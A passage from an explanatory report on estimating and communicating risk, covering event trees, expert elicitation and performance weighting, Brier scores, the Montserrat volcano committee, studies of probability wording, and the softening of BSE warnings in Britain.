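The chance that such a flow reaches the town is therefore about 1 in 500. If a resident has an even chance of getting a warning in time, and a 95 per cent chance of dying if caught in the flow, the resident's overall risk of dying is about 1 in 1,000. Newhall and Hoblitt compare this to the yearly risk in a dangerous job such as logging.

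The first probability in the table is a guess from the pattern of earthquakes, but the second comes from a record. The imaginary volcano has erupted eight times in 400 years, a base rate of 2 per cent a year. In the same period it had eight other episodes in which magma rose and did not erupt. So eight episodes out of 16 ended in an eruption, and the new unrest raises the chance from 2 per cent to 50 per cent. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer:

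(1 × 0.02) / (1 × 0.02 + 0.02) = 0.5.

The 1 is there because every eruption is preceded by unrest, and the last 0.02 is the yearly chance of unrest without an eruption. If the volcano had had 72 episodes of unrest without an eruption instead of eight, the chance of an eruption given the same signs would be only 10 per cent.

Leaving out a branch can badly distort the estimate. The table covers only moderately large eruptions. Newhall and Hoblitt give still larger ones a 5 per cent chance, a third of the chance for moderately large ones, but a larger eruption would send a flow over the northern rim about 80 per cent of the time, and that flow would reach the town about 70 per cent of the time. If larger eruptions are as likely as moderately large ones to produce a flow, this path has a probability of 0.25 × 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.0063. An analyst who left out the larger eruptions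 because they were unlikely would miss three quarters of the probability that a flow reaches the town. Newhall and Hoblitt therefore keep separate branches for rare but severe events. They also warn against adding unnecessary steps, which can make the estimate artificially low.

Treating dependent steps as independent can distort an estimate just as badly. Suppose a town's siren and its telephone network each fail one time in ten. If the same power cut stops both, the chance that both fail may be close to one in ten, but an analyst who multiplies 0.1 by 0.1 will estimate one in a hundred. The analyst should multiply the chance that the siren fails by the chance that the telephones fail when the siren has already failed.

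GSCommunityCodes' *Forecasting pyroclastic flows with a binary event tree* acknowledges that the probability of each branch in an event tree can come from past frequencies, computer models, pooled expert judgments or plain guesses. If a branch has no past record and no good model, someone has to ask experts and decide how to handle any disagreement among them.

### Asking experts and scoring their answers

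Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining and combining experts' probabilities. In a Delphi-type procedure, experts answer separately and anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own, often over several rounds. This is quick and prevents a senior professor from dominating the discussion. But in early versions, as Aspinall notes, experts gave only a single best value for each quantity, so nobody could tell how unsure they were. He also cites a review which found that simple mathematical combinations of experts' separate answers did better than methods built on interaction between experts. Groups usually did better than a lone expert, though sometimes the best member did better than the group.

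Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, devised a way to look for those better members. His classical model, as Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) describe it, treats each expert as a statistical hypothesis that evidence can count against.

The analyst first writes two sets of questions. Target questions are the ones the government needs answered. Calibration questions come from the same field, and the analyst knows the answers, or soon will, while the experts do not. For every question, each expert gives three values. She thinks the true value has a 5 per cent chance of being below the first, a 50 per cent chance of being below the second and a 95 per cent chance of being below the third. A hydrologist asked about last year's peak flow on an unfamiliar river might answer 200, 300 and 500 cubic metres a second, which means she is 90 per cent sure that the peak flow was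 between 200 and 500.

The analyst next scores the expert's calibration, the match between her stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If she judges her own uncertainty well, about one true answer in ten should fall outside her ranges. The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. Over ten questions, such an expert would have three or more true answers outside her ranges about 7 per cent of the time, and seven or more about nine times in a million. The full score also takes account of how the true answers fall on either side of her middle values. Colson and Cooke (2018) report in *Expert elicitation* that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 studies between 2006 and 2015 were statistically accurate.

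An expert could avoid most surprises by giving very wide ranges, so a second score, for information, rewards narrow ones. The analyst multiplies the calibration and information scores to get each expert's weight, and gives no weight to anyone whose calibration score is below a cutoff. The following panel is a hypothetical example.

| Expert | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight | Her chance of a collapse |
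|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 71% | 10% |
| B | 0.1 | 2 | 0.2 | 29% | 30% |
| C | 0.0001 | 3 | 0.0003 | 0 | 80% |

The panel's estimate of the chance of a collapse is 40 per cent if the experts are weighted equally and about 16 per cent if they are weighted by performance. Expert C gave the narrowest ranges, but the true values repeatedly fell outside them. Calibration scores can differ by a factor of 10,000 within a small panel, while information scores differ much less, so an expert cannot make up for poor calibration by giving narrow ranges.

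### Do performance weights help?

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, compared performance weights with equal weights in the same 33 studies. Performance weights did better in 32 of them when scored on the same questions used to set the weights. A fair test needs different questions, but the answers to the target questions seldom become known. Colson and Cooke therefore set the weights with 80 per cent of the calibration questions, scored the forecasts on the remaining 20 per cent, and repeated this for every possible split. Performance weights did better in 26 of the 33 studies on this test. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this favourable to performance weights would occur about one time in a thousand.

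Performance weights did better than equal weights on the fresh questions because they were more precise. They were about twice as informative, although their calibration score was only about 75 per cent as high. Their combined score was on average 1.44 times that of equal weights, compared with 3.36 times in the easier test. In one study, on San Diego, performance weights did worse however Colson and Cooke divided the questions. A government that worries mainly about overconfidence could reasonably prefer equal weights.

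Earlier comparisons were mixed. The first, by Robert Clemen, found that performance weights did better in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng first found a significant advantage across 28 studies, then no significant difference across 40. These researchers left out one question at a time, a test that Cooke considers biased. In his example, one expert gives a coin an 80 per cent chance of landing heads and another gives it 20 per cent. After equal numbers of heads and tails, they deserve equal weight, and their combined estimate is 50 per cent. If the analyst leaves out one tail, the expert who favours heads gets four times the other's weight, and the combined estimate for that tail falls to 32 per cent. Leaving out a head causes the opposite error, so the combined estimate is too low for whichever toss is left out.

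Colson and Cooke also combined their studies with 40 earlier ones, using a test that averages over splits of every size, and performance weights did better in 54 of the 73. Cooke invented the method, so independent confirmation would be valuable, but the evidence supports a moderate preference for performance weights, mainly when the panel's best expert is at least tolerably calibrated. The average advantage was 1.54 for those panels and 1.14 for the rest.

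### Tournaments and the Brier score

In a forecasting tournament, participants give probabilities for events that will soon either happen or not, and the organisers score those forecasts against the outcomes. IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, ran one for five years. The winning team, led by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, recruited more than 3,000 ordinary citizens and selected roughly the top 2 per cent, whom it called superforecasters. Colson and Cooke see this as an extreme kind of performance weighting, since the rest get no weight.

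At a conference, Tetlock attributed the superforecasters' success to habits rather than inside knowledge (Harvard Kennedy School, 2026). They think in probabilities, commit to numbers and revise them when new evidence arrives. He added that AI may soon match or overtake the best human forecasters.

Tournaments commonly use the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. Suppose that a hydrologist gives a 30 per cent chance of flooding on each of ten weekends, and the river floods on three of them. Her score is

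[3 × (0.3 − 1)² + 7 × (0.3 − 0)²] / 10 = 0.21.

A colleague who said 80 per cent before each of the three floods and 10 per cent before each of the seven dry weekends scores 0.019. The hydrologist's forecasts were perfectly calibrated, but she lacked what forecasters call resolution, the ability to tell a dangerous weekend from a safe one.

The score also rewards honesty. If she believes the chance is 30 per cent and says so, she can expect a score of 0.21. If she says 10 per cent to avoid alarming anyone, she can expect a worse score of 0.25.

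Because a score of 0.21 means little by itself, analysts compare it with the score of a simple baseline forecast. The Brier skill score is 1 minus the forecaster's score divided by the baseline's, so a forecaster who beats the baseline has a skill above zero. If the baseline forecast is always the base rate of 30 per cent, the hydrologist has a skill of zero and her colleague has a skill of about 0.91.

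Neither score helps much with very rare events. If an event has a true chance of 1 in 1,000, a forecaster who always says zero can expect a score of 0.001, and one who always says 1 per cent can expect about 0.0011. It would take thousands of forecasts to tell the two forecasters apart, although a government might want very different plans for a risk of zero and a risk of 1 per cent.

### Forecasting a volcano

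Scientists on Montserrat had to estimate probabilities while people were living below the volcano. An evacuation on nearby Guadeloupe in 1976 had left volcanologists quarrelling in public, and in 1994 Aspinall and a colleague proposed formal elicitation. Scientists first used it in a volcanic emergency on Montserrat. In June 1997 a pyroclastic flow killed 19 people there in an area the authorities had closed. Scientists met in Antigua that December and began the first full assessment of the risks, according to the Montserrat Volcano Observatory.

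*Risk assessment case history* (Aspinall and Wadge, 2015) describes the method that the UK government's scientific advisory committee for the volcano later used. The committee usually met every six months. Its experts reviewed the latest measurements and estimated the probabilities of between 10 and 30 developments, such as a large collapse of the lava dome, usually for the next 12 months. The committee combined their answers with Cooke's model and simulated many years to estimate the risk of death in each part of the island. A resident could learn, for instance, that he had a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying in the next year. The estimates no longer applied once anything significant happened, because the conditions behind them had changed.

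The committee later checked 110 of its probabilities against events. Of the 75 that concerned threats to life, 83 per cent had a positive Brier skill score. This is good evidence that the experts knew something, though they scored their own forecasts and only had to beat an "uninformed" one. It is harder to say how much the forecasts influenced decisions. Aspinall and Wadge could trace few decisions, if any, to specific advice from the committee, although most decisions fitted the risk levels it had reported. By the time they wrote, the volcano had killed nobody since June 1997.

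### Objections and replies

One objection is that calibration questions differ from the question that matters. A volcanologist may be good at estimating last year's gas emissions but bad at judging the chance of a collapse that happens once in a thousand years. Aspinall answers that calibration questions should closely resemble the target questions. On Montserrat, many of the target questions were also settled within a year, so the committee's record bears directly on its later forecasts. Good scores on ordinary questions cannot remove the doubt about rarer events. But if the true value keeps falling outside an expert's ranges on familiar questions, a government has little reason to trust her ranges on unfamiliar ones.

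A single number can also hide disagreement. If half a panel says 1 per cent and the other half says 41 per cent, the average is 21 per cent, which nobody on the panel believes. Averaging the ends of the experts' ranges can make this worse. When one expert expects a flood of 1 to 3 metres and another expects 7 to 9, the average range is 4 to 6 metres, which both experts think is wrong. Averaging the probabilities they give to each flood height would instead preserve both the lower and the higher forecast. Colson and Cooke describe a test of averaging ranges on the 33 studies. In 18 of them, the combined forecasts were so poorly calibrated that they failed a standard statistical check.

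Advisory bodies should publish each expert's estimate beside the average. A mayor who would act on a probability of 10 per cent or more needs to know that half his advisers put it lower. The experts do not have to accept the average as their own view. Cooke and Goossens point out that agreeing on a number is much harder than agreeing that a distribution fairly represents the group.

The most serious objection is that a probability without a base rate is only an opinion. An event tree can narrow the problem, because an event that has never happened may include steps that have happened often. For the imaginary volcano, experts could count 16 episodes of unrest, even if no flow had ever reached the town. But if every branch is a guess, the result is also a guess, and multiplying the probabilities can make it look more scientific than it is. Forecasts of AI risk often have this problem. When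 Newhall and Hoblitt deliberately biased their own estimates up or down, the final probability changed by more than a factor of ten. When they used only the assumptions they thought likely, it usually stayed within a factor of ten. An adviser who has to rely on guesses should give the range and say which branches rest on judgment alone.

The experts who would not put odds on a swine flu pandemic in 1976 still had a view of how likely it was. According to Tetlock, eminent forecasters have little reason to state their odds, because they can at best tie with everyone else and will lose status if they are wrong. But when an expert states a number, other people can ask how the expert reached it. If one geologist says 2 per cent and another says 20, they can compare their trees and may find that they disagree about a single branch, such as whether magma is rising, and so learn what to measure next.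 The *Guidelines for volcano-observatory operations during crises* recommend trees partly because building one helps an observatory record its unanswered questions.

The people who have to act may also find a rough number useful. At Mount St Helens, in the US state of Washington, geologists hesitated to give probabilities because they had so little data. Newhall and Hoblitt recall public safety officials and loggers saying that they were used to deciding under that much uncertainty, and that any figure from the geologists would be better than one they made up themselves.

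## How should a warning be worded so that it is understood?

Suppose a hydrologist puts the chance of a flood this weekend at 20 per cent and tells the mayor that a flood is "unlikely". The mayor would move the hospital's patients if he knew the chance was above 10 per cent. If he takes "unlikely" to mean about 5 per cent, he will leave them where they are, even though her estimate was high enough for him to move them. Some organisations try to prevent such misunderstandings by fixing in advance what each word means.

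### Vocabularies that tie words to numbers

*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out seven likelihood terms for the climate panel's authors. British intelligence analysts use a different scale, the Probability Yardstick, published in the UK Government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). The table lists each scale from lowest to highest probability, but terms in the same row often have different meanings.

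| IPCC term | Probability | UK yardstick term | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Remote chance | above 0 to about 5% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | Highly unlikely | about 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | Unlikely | about 25–35% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Realistic possibility | about 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely | 66–100% | Likely or probable | about 55–75% |
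| Very likely | 90–100% | Highly likely | about 80–90% |
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Almost certain | about 95% to just under 100% |

The IPCC calls a 15 per cent chance "unlikely", while British analysts call it "highly unlikely". A 60 per cent chance is "about as likely as not" on the IPCC's scale and "likely" on the British one. The IPCC's bands also overlap, with "unlikely" covering any chance from zero to a third. A mayor who would act on a risk of 10 per cent or more cannot tell from that word whether to act.

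The UK Government prefers words to numbers because a figure such as 55 per cent would look too precise for judgments that are seldom based on quantitative data. It also warns analysts against sentences like "if X were to occur then Y might happen", which let them hint at a judgment without making one. When authors know enough to give a numerical range, Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer it to any of their seven terms.

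Both organisations report confidence separately from probability. Confidence describes how well founded an estimate is. Suppose the hydrologist gives a 30 per cent chance of a flood, using a century of records and a good forecast, and an engineer gives a 30 per cent chance that an old dam will fail, after a single visit. The probabilities are the same, but one more inspection could easily move the engineer's figure to 5 or 60 per cent, which is a reason to pay for the inspection and to prepare in the meantime.

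IPCC authors rate their evidence as limited, medium or robust, and agreement as low, medium or high. They then combine the two into one of five levels of confidence, from very low to very high. British analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low after considering their information, the rigour of their analysis, and how complex and changeable the subject is. They also state where the remaining doubt comes from and, where appropriate, how to reduce it.

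The British practice has an advantage for early warnings because an analyst can attach low confidence to any probability. The IPCC guidance calls for a likelihood when authors have high or very high confidence, so a poorly understood danger may get no probability at all. Authors who know only the direction of a change can still state it and explain why they don't expect the opposite. If they know its rough size, they can give an order of magnitude and their assumptions. Under the guidance, authors should report low-confidence findings only on matters of major concern, and should explain why they are reporting them.

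### What readers take the words to mean

Defining a word does not ensure that readers learn the definition. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a survey in 17 languages with almost 11,000 valid responses. Participants read eight sentences from IPCC reports and estimated what probability each sentence was meant to convey. One randomly chosen group saw the sentences as the IPCC prints them, along with its table of definitions. The other saw the numbers beside the words every time, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)".

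| Term | Estimates inside the IPCC's band, words and separate table | Estimates inside the band, numbers beside the words |
|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | 16% | 32% |
| Unlikely | 37% | 43% |
| Likely | 38% | 48% |
| Very likely | 19% | 37% |

The share of correct readings across the four terms rose from 27 to 40 per cent, according to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*. Most wrong readings were too close to the middle of the scale. Fordham University, where Budescu works, reported that the vast majority of participants read "very likely" as around 70 per cent.

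Numbers helped in every sample and language, but most estimates still fell outside the band, even though the sentence stated it. Budescu thinks this is partly because the bands for "very likely" and "very unlikely" are much narrower than people's ordinary use of the words. He and his colleagues asked the American participants what the terms meant to them in daily life, drew new bands from the answers, and rescored the Australian and British responses. About 40 per cent fell inside the new bands, compared with 26 per cent for the IPCC's. The share rose because the definitions were closer to readers' own usage, not because readers understood more. He recommends new bands that do not overlap, with a numerical range beside the word every time, and would let authors narrow the range when their evidence allows it.

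### Why a small chance of disaster can sound reassuring

People who read "very unlikely" as more probable than the IPCC intends would be expected to worry more than it intends. But wording also affects what readers pay attention to. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) reports eight experiments with 4,150 participants that compared "unlikely" with phrases such as "a small probability".

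In one study, 481 people in the UK saw either "it is unlikely" or "there is a small possibility". Both groups took their phrase to mean a chance of around 20 per cent, though the estimate was slightly higher for "unlikely". When asked to complete a sentence about a possible flood, 97 per cent of those who saw "unlikely" chose a reason why the flood would not happen, compared with 20 per cent of those who saw "a small possibility". When asked to use a graph of climate model results to pick a rise in sea level that fitted the phrase, 60 per cent of the "unlikely" group picked one that none of the models had produced, compared with 11 per cent of the other group.

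Juanchich and colleagues suggest that this comes from ordinary conversation, where people say "unlikely" to disagree with someone who sounds too sure. Someone who thinks the chance of rain is 30 per cent will call rain unlikely if another person has put it at 50 per cent, but will say there is a chance of rain if the other person has put it at 10 per cent. In the same experiment, 48 per cent of participants thought that a scientist who called a temperature rise "unlikely" was disagreeing with other scientists, compared with 22 per cent when the scientist called it "a small possibility".

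A probability word can act as advice. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) found that words convey an implied recommendation more clearly than they convey a probability, and that numbers do the reverse. A mayor who hears that a disaster is "unlikely" may conclude that no precautions are needed. Such reassurance can be deadly when the event is severe, as it was in the Italian city of L'Aquila before the 2009 earthquake. In the University of Essex's *Public trust in science undermined by IPCC risk language* (2025), Juanchich points out that no community can safely ignore a 20 per cent chance of an extreme rise in sea level, though such a chance counts as "unlikely" on the IPCC's scale.

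The evidence that wording changes what people feel or do is less consistent. In an experiment with 802 people, four descriptions of the chance of 3°C of warming produced about the same level of concern. In a later experiment with 873 people, "a small probability" caused more concern than "unlikely". Juanchich and colleagues also cite an earlier computer game in which players were less likely to evacuate when told that a landslide was "unlikely" than when told that it had "a small probability". Juanchich and colleagues have not yet tested whether policymakers react as the British public did.

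Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest that authors consider giving both the chance that something will happen and the chance that it won't, because a 10 per cent chance of dying sounds worse than a 90 per cent chance of surviving. But in the experiment on 3°C of warming, participants who read that warming would "likely" not reach 3°C thought about it not happening, much as the "unlikely" group did. They also guessed that only 40 in 100 climate scientists would agree, compared with 62 for those who read "a 10–33% probability". If the hydrologist gives both figures, she should start with the chance of the flood.

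### Likelihood, severity and confidence

A single rating such as "moderate risk" can conceal very different dangers. Suppose a dam has a 5 per cent chance of failing and killing 200 people, and a mountain road has a 50 per cent chance of a rockfall that would kill 20. Both risks average ten deaths. The town might close the road today, but for the dam it may do better to prepare an evacuation and watch the gauges. An official who sees only "moderate" for both can't tell which response is right, and one who sees only the probabilities may overlook the dam.

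The UK's National Risk Register, a public list of the emergencies the government plans for, keeps likelihood and severity separate. For each risk, planners describe a reasonable worst case, the most severe version they consider plausible enough to prepare for. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessments* gives the percentage chance that this version will occur at least once in a stated period, and a separate assessment of its impact across seven categories. For terrorism and cyber attacks, analysts combine estimates of the attackers' intent and capability and the target's vulnerability into one percentage, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*. A chart shows likelihood on one axis and impact on the other.

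A warning should state confidence in a separate sentence from probability, because "we have low confidence that the dam will fail" could mean that failure is improbable or that nobody knows. The problem is worse in a conditional warning, where an engineer may be very unsure whether the dam will fail but quite sure that, if it does, the water will reach the hospital. Mastrandrea and colleagues advise authors to judge the cause and the effect separately in such cases, especially if the effect is both grave and well understood. If the engineer gives a single rating for both, readers will think she also doubts that a dam failure would flood the hospital.

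### Does admitting uncertainty lower trust?

Many scientists fear that people will stop trusting them if they admit what they don't know. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested whether this happens in five experiments with 5,780 people. One of the experiments ran on the BBC News website.

In the first study, 1,122 participants each read a short text about unemployment in the UK, tigers in India or global warming. In the text about unemployment, one group learned only that an official report estimated the number of unemployed people at 1,484,000. A second group also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third read that there was some uncertainty and that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower". On a scale from 1 to 7, average trust in the number was 4.52 when no uncertainty was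 mentioned, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the verbal statement. The difference between the first two was small enough to be due to chance. Trust in the writers of the report was almost the same with the range as without it, and slightly lower with the verbal statement.

In the second experiment, again only the verbal statement lowered trust in the number, but this time neither version lowered trust in the source. Across all five experiments, van der Bles and colleagues found only a small loss of trust, mostly when uncertainty was expressed in words. Their verbal statement gave readers much less information than the range did, so the comparison is partly between a vague admission of uncertainty and a precise one. They also studied facts about the past and present, and a reader may be more forgiving of uncertainty in an unemployment count than in a forecast she uses to decide whether to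 leave her home.

### Do people decide better with a probability?

*The Effects of the Use of Uncertainty Estimates on Weather-Related Decision-Making* describes three experiments by the psychologists Joslyn and LeClerc in which participants played the manager of a company that salts a town's roads in winter. On each of 120 trials, they received a forecast of the night's lowest temperature and decided whether to salt the roads. Some saw a single temperature, and others also saw an estimate of its uncertainty, a recommendation, or both. Salting cost money, but not salting on a freezing night brought a much larger penalty.

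The manager faces the same cost-loss problem as the mayor. In a later experiment by the same researchers, with 354 students, salting cost $1,000 a day. If the penalty were $5,000, she should salt whenever the chance of freezing is above 20 per cent. She can't tell whether it is from a forecast of 1°C, but she can from "1°C, with a 30 per cent chance of freezing". PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* reports that warnings in the later experiment were most effective when they included a probability. A project summarised on Grantome, a database of research grants, likewise found that people generally made better weather decisions when given numerical uncertainty than when given a single predicted outcome.

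*Communication of uncertainty in temperature forecasts* (2015) found, however, that uncertainty information was damaging in some cases. It also found that participants responded faster to a graph than to a table. The road managers had 120 nights to learn how to use a forecast, but a mayor may face one major flood in his career, so he needs someone to explain beforehand what a 20 per cent chance means for his decision.

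### When the unlikely event happens

When an event given a 20 per cent chance happens, as it will one time in five, the adviser's reputation may depend on how she worded the warning. Jenkins, Harris and Lark, in *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur*, asked 291 people to read about an erupting volcano. Each of four groups saw a different wording of a volcanologist's forecast that the lava would travel 3.5 kilometres: "unlikely", "20% likelihood", "unlikely (20% likelihood)" or "20% likelihood (unlikely)". The participants rated the volcanologist's knowledge and trustworthiness before and after learning that the lava had gone further than 3.5 kilometres.

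Her credibility fell in all four groups, most when she had used only the word and least when she had used only the number. The drop was significantly smaller with the number alone than with the word followed by the number. Across three experiments, Jenkins and colleagues found that numbers preserved credibility best, whether she gave a single figure or a range. An adviser who worries about false precision can therefore give a range without losing this advantage.

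In earlier research, people looked at a chart of possible flood distances and then completed sentences such as "It is unlikely that the floodwater will extend __ km". They tended to choose a distance beyond anything in the chart, as if "unlikely" meant "never". This still happened when a number followed the word, but almost disappeared when the number came first. So "20 per cent (unlikely)" is safer than "unlikely (20 per cent)".

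Collins and Mandel repeated the comparison and found the same advantage for numbers when a low-probability event happened. When it did not happen, forecasters who had used words did better, and for high-probability forecasts the wording made no difference. This gives advisers a poor incentive to use words for low-probability risks. If an event has a 20% chance, an adviser will look better for having said "unlikely" four times out of five, but lives may depend on the fifth, when the event happens. An advisory body would therefore do well to require numbers as a rule rather than leave the choice to each member.

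### The parts of a usable warning

A warning that an official can act on has eight parts.

| Part | What the official needs it for |
|---|---|
| Event | To know exactly what the probability refers to |
| Period | To know how long the danger lasts |
| Probability range | To compare with the threshold for action |
| Basis, with confidence | To judge how far to rely on the range |
| Consequence | To work out the loss |
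| What would change the estimate | To know what to watch |
| Date of review | To know when the warning expires |
| Action to prepare | To know what is worth doing now |

A warning should name a specific event, because the chance of some flood is always higher than the chance of one that reaches the hospital. It should also state the period, because a 5 per cent chance over three months becomes about 19 per cent over a year if the risk stays the same. Finally, it should explain the basis for the judgment. The UK Government's *PHIA common analytical standards* asks analysts to separate judgments based on information from those based only on assumptions, and to understand what follows if an assumption is wrong.

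In an invented example, the engineer in the river town first writes:

> The condition of the upper dam gives some cause for concern, but a serious failure is unlikely at present and we will continue to monitor the situation.

The mayor could file this and forget it. A usable version, also invented, might read:

> There is a 3 to 8 per cent chance that the upper dam will fail before 31 March. If it does, water will reach the hospital within 40 minutes and could drown anyone on the ground floor. We recommend reserving ambulances and beds in the next town now. We based this probability on leakage readings since October and the separate estimates of four engineers. We have low confidence in it because nobody has inspected the foundations, but high confidence in the arrival time, which comes from a survey of the valley. We will raise the estimate above 20 per cent if the leakage doubles, and lower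 it below 1 per cent if an inspection finds the foundations sound. We will review this warning on 15 January, or on the day the leakage doubles.

The whole range is below the 10 per cent at which the mayor would move the patients, but it is high enough to justify some cheap preparation if the leakage usually gives him warning in time.

The second version is about five times as long as the first, and other people will shorten it. An assistant may summarise it for the mayor, and a newspaper may print one line. They may keep the comforting estimate and drop the grave consequence, as happened to a sentence about BSE, or mad cow disease, in Britain. The engineer can make this less likely by putting the probability, the consequence and the action at the top, so that they remain if someone cuts the text from the bottom.

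Some bodies cannot supply every part of a warning. The IPCC is not allowed to recommend a policy, so it would have to replace the last part with a list of options and what each would achieve. An adviser who cannot give a defensible probability should say so and give the other seven parts.

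## What happened when early warnings were softened, and when they were acted on?

In February 1989, a group of British scientists published a reassurance about BSE, a new cattle disease, followed by a warning that the consequences would be serious if they were wrong. For the next seven years, ministers repeated the reassurance far more often than the warning. In Italy in 2009, an official told the public that scientists saw no danger, a week before an earthquake killed more than 300 people in L'Aquila. Governments did better with the ozone layer, agreeing to limit CFCs before scientists had proved how much damage they were doing.

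### BSE in Britain

Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, destroys the brains of cattle. British vets identified it in November 1986 and soon traced it to feed that contained the remains of other animals. The disease looked much like scrapie, which British sheep had carried for more than 200 years without any sign of harming people. If BSE had come from scrapie and still behaved like it, beef was probably safe. But as van Zwanenberg and Millstone point out in *‘Mad cow disease’ 1980s–2000*, nobody could be sure of either assumption. Experiments had shown that once scrapie jumped to a new species, scientists could not predict which others it would infect. Scientists also had no test that could detect BSE in cattle before they looked ill.

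The Ministry of Agriculture had to both protect consumers and promote the farming industry. In February 1988 its officials proposed slaughtering sick cattle, which farmers were still selling for food, and compensating the farmers. The minister, John MacGregor, refused. His private secretary explained that MacGregor wanted to know where the offsetting savings would come from and thought the policy would hurt exports.

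Van Zwanenberg and Millstone estimate that compensation for the 1,200 or so cattle known to have fallen ill by mid-1988 would have cost roughly £1.5 million. Eradication would have required slaughtering almost the whole British herd, which might have cost £12 billion to £15 billion. Suppose, for illustration, that an outbreak in people would do £1.5 billion of harm and that removing the sick cattle would prevent a tenth of it. By the cost-loss rule, removing them is worth the money if the chance of an outbreak is above 1 per cent, while slaughtering the herd would cost more than the harm from the outbreak. An official who believed the danger was remote could therefore still have a good reason to keep sick cows out of the food supply.

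The Chief Medical Officer heard about BSE only in March 1988, 17 months after the ministry did. He insisted on expert advice, and the government appointed a working party under Sir Richard Southwood, a zoologist. At its first meeting, on 20 June 1988, the working party demanded that sick cattle stay out of food and that farmers receive compensation. Compulsory slaughter began on 8 August.

### What Southwood wrote and what ministers said

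The working party's full report came out on 27 February 1989. Southwood and his colleagues wrote that the risk of transmission to humans "appears remote" and that BSE was most unlikely to have any implications for human health. They added that "if our assessments of these likelihoods are incorrect, the implications would be extremely serious."

MacGregor summarised the report for the House of Commons in a written answer, printed in Hansard (1989), the official record of Parliament. He said the implications "would be serious" if the assessment proved incorrect, leaving out the scientists' word "extremely". He also called the risk "very remote", where the scientists had written only "remote". Baroness Trumpington gave the same answer in the House of Lords, with the same two changes, according to Hansard.

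The changes are small, and MacGregor did at least pass the warning on. On baby food, he went further than the working party, promising to ban ingredients that it had only advised manufacturers to avoid. But both changes made the danger sound smaller, and neither was based on new evidence.

The original warning was also hard to use because Southwood's group gave no probability, set no date for a review, and did not list the observations that should make a reader doubt their estimate. Two such observations soon followed.

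Vets had confirmed 2,888 cases of BSE in cattle by 17 February 1989. A junior minister, Donald Thompson, told the Commons that new cases would probably continue at the current rate until 1993 and fall to a low level by 1996, though he called any estimate tentative. In 1992 alone, vets confirmed more than 36,000 cases. Far more infected meat was therefore reaching people than was expected when the working party wrote its report.

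Second, scientists found from 1990 that domestic cats could catch BSE from food, although cats do not catch scrapie. The reassuring argument from 200 years of scrapie depended on BSE behaving like scrapie, which BSE now clearly did not.

Ministers still grew more confident. In May 1990 the government's new Spongiform Encephalopathy Advisory Committee (SEAC) told policymakers that nobody could justifiably say there was no risk to humans. On 7 June the agriculture minister, by then John Gummer, told the Commons that there was "clear scientific evidence that British beef is perfectly safe". Van Zwanenberg and Millstone also describe a SEAC draft from that year on the safety of beef, which included the statement that no scientist could give an absolute guarantee of safety. The draft circulated among officials for comment, and one later assured ministers that the "most potentially inflammatory"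 passages were gone.

### The offal ban

Southwood's group had advised keeping cattle offal out of baby food but not out of other food. This looked inconsistent, because infected brain that could harm a baby might also harm a six-year-old. Southwood explained in 1996 that a ban on all cattle brains had seemed "a no-goer" because the ministry "already thought our proposals were pretty revolutionary". A minister who read the report in 1989 could not have known that the scientists had left out a precaution because they expected him to refuse it.

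The ministry introduced the wider ban anyway in November 1989, keeping the brain, spinal cord, spleen and certain other organs of cattle over six months old out of human food. By then one of the government's advisers had privately recommended a similar measure to the pet food industry, and manufacturers were about to stop using the organs voluntarily. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone cite an estimate that people ate 30,000 infected cattle between mid-1988 and the ban, counting only animals at least halfway through the incubation period.

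The offal ban was probably the British public's most important protection, but slaughterhouses often applied it badly. The official BSE Inquiry (Phillips, Bridgeman and Ferguson-Smith, 2000) found that the government had played down the ban's importance to public health. Many of the people enforcing it did not know that the offal might be dangerous to humans. Those who thought the rule was only about waste had little reason to search a carcass for the last few centimetres of spinal cord. In 1995, government vets found pieces of cord still attached to carcasses that inspectors had already passed as fit to eat.

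Another gap was the use of machines to strip the last scraps of meat from the backbone for cheap products such as burgers. Any spinal cord left in the backbone could end up in them too. The government did not stop this until December 1995.

### A gauge without a plan

On 20 March 1996 the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, told the Commons about ten people, all under 42, with a previously unknown form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (CJD), a fatal brain disease. SEAC had concluded that the most likely explanation was exposure to BSE before the offal ban.

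Doctors spotted these cases because the government had paid for a surveillance unit to watch for changes in CJD, a precaution that followed from the Southwood report. But the government had no contingency plan for what to do if the unit found a change.

The BSE Inquiry records that in January 1996 a Dr Godfrey advised planning for an outcome that still seemed improbable. To make such a plan, ministers would have had to decide in advance which cattle to keep out of food, who would pay the farmers and what to tell other countries. Instead, they decided all this in a few days in March. Their main new rule on food required butchery plants to remove the bones from cattle over 30 months old. About a week later, they banned the sale of any meat from those cattle. By then the European Union had stopped Britain from exporting beef anywhere in the world.

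The new disease, variant CJD, has since killed 178 people in the UK. Nobody can say how many of them would have lived if the offal ban had come a year earlier, because doctors do not know when each victim became infected.

### What the Inquiry concluded

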